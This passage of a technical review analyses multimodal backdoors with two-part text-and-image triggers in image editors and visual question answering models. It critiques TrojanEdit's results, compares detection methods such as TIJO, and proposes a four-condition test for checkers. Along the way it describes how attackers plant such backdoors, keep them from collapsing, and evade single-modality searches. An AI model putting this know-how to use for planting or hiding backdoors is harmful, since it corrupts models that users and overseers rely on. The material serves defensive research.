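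A bigger problem is that the printed training algorithm doesn't fit the reported results. It calculates one gradient from examples with only the text part and another from examples with only the image part, then balances the two and adds them together. Both gradients push the model towards the target, so this should produce an either-part trigger, with high success rates in the first two rows of the table. The reported rate in both rows is 0%. Rescaling the gradients can't explain this, because neither gradient trains the model to edit normally when only one part is present.

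An earlier version of the paper describes a step that could explain the combined trigger. Guo and colleagues added training examples that had only one part of the trigger and a normal edit as the correct result, to teach the model to ignore either part alone. Wang and colleagues' data lacked such examples. If Guo and colleagues still included them in the later experiments, these examples may have produced the combined trigger, and the balancing may have mattered little. Testing the two steps separately would show how much each contributes.

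An attacker must control the training to change gradients, but someone who only supplies data could add examples that pair only one part of the trigger with a normal result.

The earlier version also tested 15 pairs of image and text triggers. The best pair, a patch with the word "trigger", had an average success rate of 97.0%, compared with 87.8% for the patch and 92.7% for the word when each was the model's only trigger. The false activation rates are more informative, since the success rate was measured on inputs with both parts and would look the same after a collapse. When an exclamation mark was the only trigger, an average of 26.7% of clean inputs produced the target, but adding the patch to the trigger reduced this to 0%. The image part therefore seems to have had some effect, though with other image parts the rate was as high as 10.8%.

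Guo and colleagues also claim that a combined trigger damages normal edits less than a text trigger does. In the later version they support this with similarity scores between edited and original pictures, but some of those scores look like a copying error. For the style target, TrojanEdit's similarity scores on the four editing models are 95%, 98%, 96% and 95%, the same as its attack success rates. The scores for BAGM, one of the text attacks in the comparison, also match its success rates on all four models. The scores for the fixed-image target don't have this problem, and they do support the claim. TrojanEdit averaged 81.25% on that target, compared with 70% to 75% for the text attacks.

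## Whether combined triggers are harder to detect

A combined trigger, which needs a text part and an image part at once, should be harder to detect than a trigger in one modality. Users will rarely supply both parts by accident. Someone who tests only prompts or only images always leaves one part out, so the model behaves normally. A filter that checks only one input can miss the trigger because that part may look harmless on its own.

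A combined trigger activates the backdoor only when both parts are present, so an attacker can use parts that are far too common to serve as triggers on their own, such as TrojanEdit's exclamation mark. Filters are less likely to flag such ordinary parts. Accidental activation stays rare only if the two parts are unrelated. For example, a stop sign in the picture and the words "stop sign" in the instruction would often occur together.

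Measurements of false activation only partly support the argument. Guo and colleagues compared TrojanEdit on four editing models with nine attacks that use a trigger in only one modality. When the target was a fixed image, clean inputs produced it 0.25% of the time on average with TrojanEdit and between 2% and 27.5% with the others. When the target was a style, TrojanEdit's rate was 1.25%, while five of the other nine had a rate of zero. The attacks also differ in their triggers and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a two-part trigger.

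### What a search would cost

CLIP's vocabulary has 49,408 tokens. A checker who suspects a one-token trigger could generate one picture per token, each from a prompt containing that token. If the trigger also has an image part, and the checker has 1,000 candidate patches, they have to try every token with every patch. The table assumes two seconds per picture.

| Search | Pictures to generate | Time |
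|---|---|---|
| Every token, with an ordinary picture | 49,408 | 27 hours |
| Every patch, with an ordinary prompt | 1,000 | 33 minutes |
| Every token with every patch | 49,408,000 | 3.1 years |

These figures are based on the assumptions that the text part is a single token, that the image part is on the list, and that one test is enough to reveal the target. The second assumption is the weakest. The watermarks that Chen and colleagues used as triggers carry 100-bit messages, so there are about $10^{30}$ of them, and no list of patches would include them. A patch can also fail if it is the wrong size or in the wrong place.

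The total also assumes that the checker tests one pair at a time. If the trigger still works alongside other words and patches, the checker can put 50 tokens in each prompt and ten patches in each picture, which reduces the search to 98,900 pictures, or about 55 hours. Testing in groups would miss a backdoor that depends on the surrounding words, and prompts made of 50 random tokens produce strange pictures in which a target may be hard to recognise.

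A second text token multiplies the number of tests a search needs by 49,408, while the image part in this example multiplies it by 1,000. By this measure, a two-token text trigger is harder to find than a combined trigger with one token and one patch.

A checker who has the weights doesn't need to try every token. Suppose a loss $L$ measures how far the model is from producing a suspected target. If $e$ is the vector of the current token and $e_i$ that of a possible replacement, the effect of the replacement is roughly

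$$\Delta L\approx(e_i-e)^{\top}\,\nabla_e L$$

One gradient calculation therefore gives an estimate for every token in the dictionary. The checker tests the most promising tokens and repeats the process. A patch is even easier to search for, because its pixels can be changed gradually.

A simple model shows why this shortcut fails if the checker searches only one modality. Let $p$ and $q$ measure how closely the candidate text and the candidate image match the two parts of the trigger, from 0 to 1, and suppose that the backdoor's effect is $pq$. The benefit of improving the text is then

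$$\frac{\partial(pq)}{\partial p}=q$$

With an ordinary picture, $q$ is 0, so no change to the prompt seems to help, even when the prompt is nearly right. A joint search that happens to start with $q=0.1$ has a weak signal to follow, and improving either the prompt or the picture strengthens the signal for the other.

A checker might also shorten the search by using the model's activations to pick out the 500 most suspicious tokens. Trying those with all 1,000 patches would take under 12 days. This works only if half of a combined trigger detectably changes the activations even when the output is normal.

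### Dual-key backdoors in question answering

*Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering* (Walmer, Sikka and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea of a combined trigger. Its models choose answers to questions about pictures and don't generate images. In the main example, a small patch in the centre of the picture and the word "consider" at the start of the question together make the model answer "wallet". Walmer and colleagues argue that the main advantage of requiring both parts is stealth, because a user is much less likely to discover the backdoor by accident.

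The model receives a picture only through an object detector, a separate network that finds and describes objects. The attacker cannot change this detector, and it may miss a plain coloured square. Walmer and colleagues therefore also optimised patches until the detector consistently recognised something in them, such as purple flowers.

The altered examples made up 1% of the training data and were divided into three equal groups. The first group had both parts of the trigger, the word and the patch, and the answer "wallet". The second had only the word and the third only the patch, and both kept their correct answers, which taught the model not to answer "wallet" when it saw just one part. The table shows how often the model gave the target answer when trained with and without these one-part examples.

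| Patch | One-part examples | Both parts | Word only | Patch only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Yes | 78.5% | 22.7% | 0.05% |
| Plain | No | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Optimised | Yes | 98.3% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Optimised | No | 99.99% | 98.2% | 0.02% |

Without training examples that contained only one part of the trigger, the backdoor came to respond to the text alone. When these were included, the optimised patch produced an almost perfect combined trigger, but the backdoor trained with the plain patch often activated when only the word was present. Larger models tended to learn the combination better. With optimised patches, the smallest model gave the target answer to 12.2% of questions that contained only the word, compared with 7.2% for one of the largest, although the full trigger worked about equally well in both.

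Walmer and colleagues also tested whether a backdoor leaves a recognisable pattern in the weights by training simple classifiers on the final-layer weights of clean and backdoored models. The classifiers separated the two groups with an AUROC of 54% for combined triggers with plain patches, 60% for combined triggers with optimised patches, and between 53% and 61% for triggers in one modality. These results were all only slightly better than guessing, and combining triggers made no clear difference.

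Their example attention maps are more informative. The model's attention moved precisely to the patch when both parts of an optimised trigger were present, but stayed on the objects needed to answer the question when the patch appeared without the word. A detector that reads attention might therefore detect the backdoor in use, but a search over pictures alone might find nothing unusual, even inside the model.

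### Searching for both parts together

Sur, Sikka and colleagues (2023), in *TIJO*, built a trigger inversion method for these question-answering models. It searches for the word and the image part at the same time. Since the checker doesn't know the attacker's answer, TIJO tries every answer the model can give:

1. Choose a possible target answer, a starting word and a starting image pattern.
2. Add the word and the pattern to a small set of clean examples, and measure how far the model is from giving the chosen answer to all of them.
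3. Use the gradient to pick a better word and adjust the pattern, then repeat.
4. Do the same for every other answer, and keep the lowest loss.

A low loss suggests a backdoor. To decide how low is suspicious, Sur and colleagues trained a classifier on models they knew to be clean or backdoored.

The image pattern isn't a patch of pixels. When they tried to optimise pixels, the object detector often discarded the patch, which left no gradient to follow. They instead added the pattern directly to the detector's descriptions of the picture. If $q$ is the question, $D(x)$ the detector's description of picture $x$, $w$ the candidate word and $f$ the added pattern, the search minimises

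$$\mathbb E\big[\mathcal L\big(\tilde y,\;M(w\oplus q,\;D(x)+f)\big)\big]$$

where $M$ is the suspect model, $\tilde y$ the chosen answer and $\mathcal L$ the usual classification loss. The detector describes 36 regions of each picture. Adding the pattern to all of them gave an AUROC of 92% on combined triggers, compared with 72% when it was added to only one.

The next table gives the AUROC for TIJO and for versions of it that search only text or only images.

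| Trigger in the tested models | Text search | Image search | Joint search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 98% | 52% | 98% |
| Plain patch | 39% | 100% | 99% |
| Optimised patch | 40% | 99% | 95% |
| Word and plain patch | 41% | 70% | 97% |
| Word and optimised patch | 43% | 57% | 86% |
| All combined triggers | 46% | 67% | 92% |

A search in one modality works almost perfectly when that modality contains the whole trigger, but badly when it contains only half. This is the strongest evidence that combined triggers are harder to find, but most of the difficulty disappears when the checker searches both modalities. With the joint search, adding a word to a patch trigger lowers the detection rate by two percentage points for plain patches and nine for optimised ones. The nine-point difference is uncertain because the 86% has a margin of about ten points.

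Sur and colleagues describe their result as an improvement from 60% to 92% over the best single-modality methods, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) repeats both figures. The 60% comes from the test of the weights. Three earlier methods that search one modality scored between 48% and 50% on combined triggers, so the gain over those methods is larger than described.

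Searching both modalities also gives the optimiser more freedom to find patterns that no attacker planted, and some clean models had a loss close to zero. Sur and colleagues also tried to classify models by how often the recovered trigger changed the answer. The AUROC was at least 90% for searches in one modality but only 53% for the joint search on combined triggers, because joint patterns could change the answers of clean models too.

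These results come from question answering and don't apply directly to image generation, where the checker has no list of possible answers to try. TIJO also needs a collection of models labelled as clean or backdoored, which few people checking an image editor would have.

### TrojanEdit's defence tests

Guo and colleagues provide direct evidence for image models. They applied TIJO to editing models with TrojanEdit's combined trigger and obtained these ranges from four sets of results:

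| Search | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Text only | 14.0% to 32.6% |
| Image only | 11.1% to 24.4% |
| Joint | 18.7% to 41.2% |

TIJO's scores against their attack are too low to support their conclusion that it is simply ineffective. All 12 are below 50%, which would happen by chance only once in 4,096 times if the results were independent, though they probably aren't, because the searches share models. The lowest scores suggest that TIJO separated the models but ranked them the wrong way round, as T2IShield's covariance test did with sentence-structure triggers. A reversed score or a mistake in the test is at least as plausible as a trigger that TIJO cannot find.

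Guo and colleagues don't explain how they adapted TIJO to editing models, which have neither an object detector nor a list of answers. They also don't say how many clean and backdoored models they compared, and with only a few of each, an AUROC can be far from 50% by chance.

The missing control is an even bigger problem. Showing that the combination makes detection harder would require running the same version of TIJO on the same editing models with a text trigger alone and with an image trigger alone. If it scored 20% on those as well, the adapted method would be at fault. Sur and colleagues had this control for question answering, where the matching search scored at least 98%.

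The paper's other two defence tests measure whether the backdoor can be disabled, not whether it can be detected. Guo and colleagues compressed the input pictures to 60% quality, and the attack still succeeded more than 85% of the time. Compression doesn't affect the text part of the trigger, an exclamation mark, and it hardly changes the image part, a plain white square 16 pixels wide. Chen and colleagues' watermarks, which had no text part, also survived compression about 85% of the time.

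Removing up to 10% of the network's neurons also left the success rate above 85%. Jiang and colleagues had disabled noise-triggered backdoors by pruning as little as 1% to 2% of the channels, but they chose the channels using a recovered trigger, which may explain the difference. Again, Guo and colleagues didn't test a backdoor with a trigger in only one modality, so neither test shows that a two-part trigger made the attack more robust.

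### Why the extra part may not help the attacker

A trigger meant to need both parts often works with only one. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on InstructPix2Pix, the text part accounted for nearly all of the trigger's effect in every setting. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of 12 attacks on models that answer in text, also found that the text part usually dominates the image part. In one test on LLaVA-1.5, a simple image trigger never made the model refuse a request, while a text trigger and a combined trigger always did.

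After a collapse, searching over prompts alone is enough, which in the earlier example reduces the number of pictures needed from 49 million to 49,408. An attacker can prevent the collapse by including training examples that contain only one part of the trigger, so finding no text trigger doesn't rule out a combined one. The prompt-only search should still come first.

Even a partial collapse gives the checker an opening. In Walmer and colleagues' models with a plain patch, the word alone produced the target answer for 22.7% of questions. If each question behaved independently, trying the word on 20 questions would reveal the backdoor with a probability of

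$$1-0.773^{20}\approx99.4\%$$

Yet the text search by Sur and colleagues scored only 41% on combined triggers with plain patches. This is probably because their loss averages over all the examples, so a word that changes fewer than a quarter of the answers doesn't stand out. A checker searching for combined triggers should therefore also look for words that occasionally produce the same strange result.

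A search in one modality may even find a trigger that was planted in the other. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Skin*, took multimodal language models with a backdoor in one modality and used the internal representation that both modalities share to construct a working trigger in the other, without altering that second modality's training data. They present this as an attack, but it could also help a checker, because pixels are easier to optimise than words. Their models produce text and started with backdoors in one modality, so it is not yet known whether an optimised picture could replace the missing text part of a combined trigger.

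An attacker has to supply both parts of the trigger to activate the backdoor, so a detector that monitors the model in use can look for the effect without knowing where the trigger is. *BlackMirror* compares the request with the generated picture. Backdoor Sentinel, by Wang and colleagues, looks for abrupt changes in the denoiser's predictions, which the instruction and the uploaded picture both influence. Either approach could in principle work on a combined trigger, but BlackMirror would need to take the uploaded picture into account, since much of an edited picture should come from it rather than the instruction.

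The tests of these detectors don't yet show whether combined triggers are harder to detect. *BlackMirror*, Backdoor Sentinel and *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* all used text triggers, as did *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), which covers five attacks and models as recent as Stable Diffusion 3.5. One of its measures is the share of triggered prompts in which the detector identifies every trigger token. A detector could score perfectly on this measure and still miss the image part of a combined trigger.

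The case that combined triggers are harder to detect is therefore strongest when a defender searches a model before it is used and checks only one modality. The case is much weaker when the search covers the modalities jointly, and it is largely untested for detection while the model is in use.

### A four-condition test for an editing model

Once a checker has a suspicious piece of text and a suspicious image feature, a simple test can show how the two work together. The pair might come from a request that a detector flagged or from a joint search.

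1. Collect 50 ordinary pictures from a trusted source and write an editing instruction for each.
2. Make three more versions of each request: one with the suspicious text, one with the suspicious image feature, and one with both.
3. Run all four versions through the suspect model with the same starting noise, then do the same with a clean copy of the base model.
4. Decide in advance what counts as the target, and judge the results without knowing which version produced them.

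If the image feature is a watermark or style that the checker can't isolate, the checker can use the flagged picture as the triggered input and an unrelated picture as the clean one. A cropped or compressed copy of the flagged picture isn't a safe clean input, because it may still contain the trigger.

| Clean | Text only | Image only | Both | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
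| Normal | Normal | Normal | Target | Combined trigger | Search text and images jointly |
| Normal | Target | Normal | Target | Text trigger, possibly after a collapse | Search and screen prompts |
| Normal | Normal | Target | Target | Image trigger | Search and screen pictures |
| Normal | Target | Target | Target | Either-part trigger, or two backdoors with the same target | Screen both inputs separately |
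| Normal | Normal | Normal | Normal | This pair isn't a trigger, or the test changed it | Rerun the original request exactly |
| Target | Target | Target | Target | Something else causes the result | Compare with the clean copy and look for a feature shared by all the inputs |

If one part produces the target alone but both together don't, the parts may be interfering with each other, or adding one may have damaged the other. The checker should repeat the test with the patch in another position or the text elsewhere in the instruction. The checker should also be cautious if either part seems to work alone and the image feature came from an optimiser, because the search may have created an image trigger for a backdoor that the attacker planted only in text.

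Results will often fall between these patterns, so the checker should record a rate for each of the four conditions instead of a yes or no. Rates of 0% on clean inputs, 23% with the text trigger alone, 0% with the image trigger alone and 78% with both would indicate a combined trigger that the model learned imperfectly, like Walmer and colleagues' plain patch. A small sample can miss cases where one trigger sometimes works alone. If none of 50 text-only requests produces the target, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 requests, all without the target.
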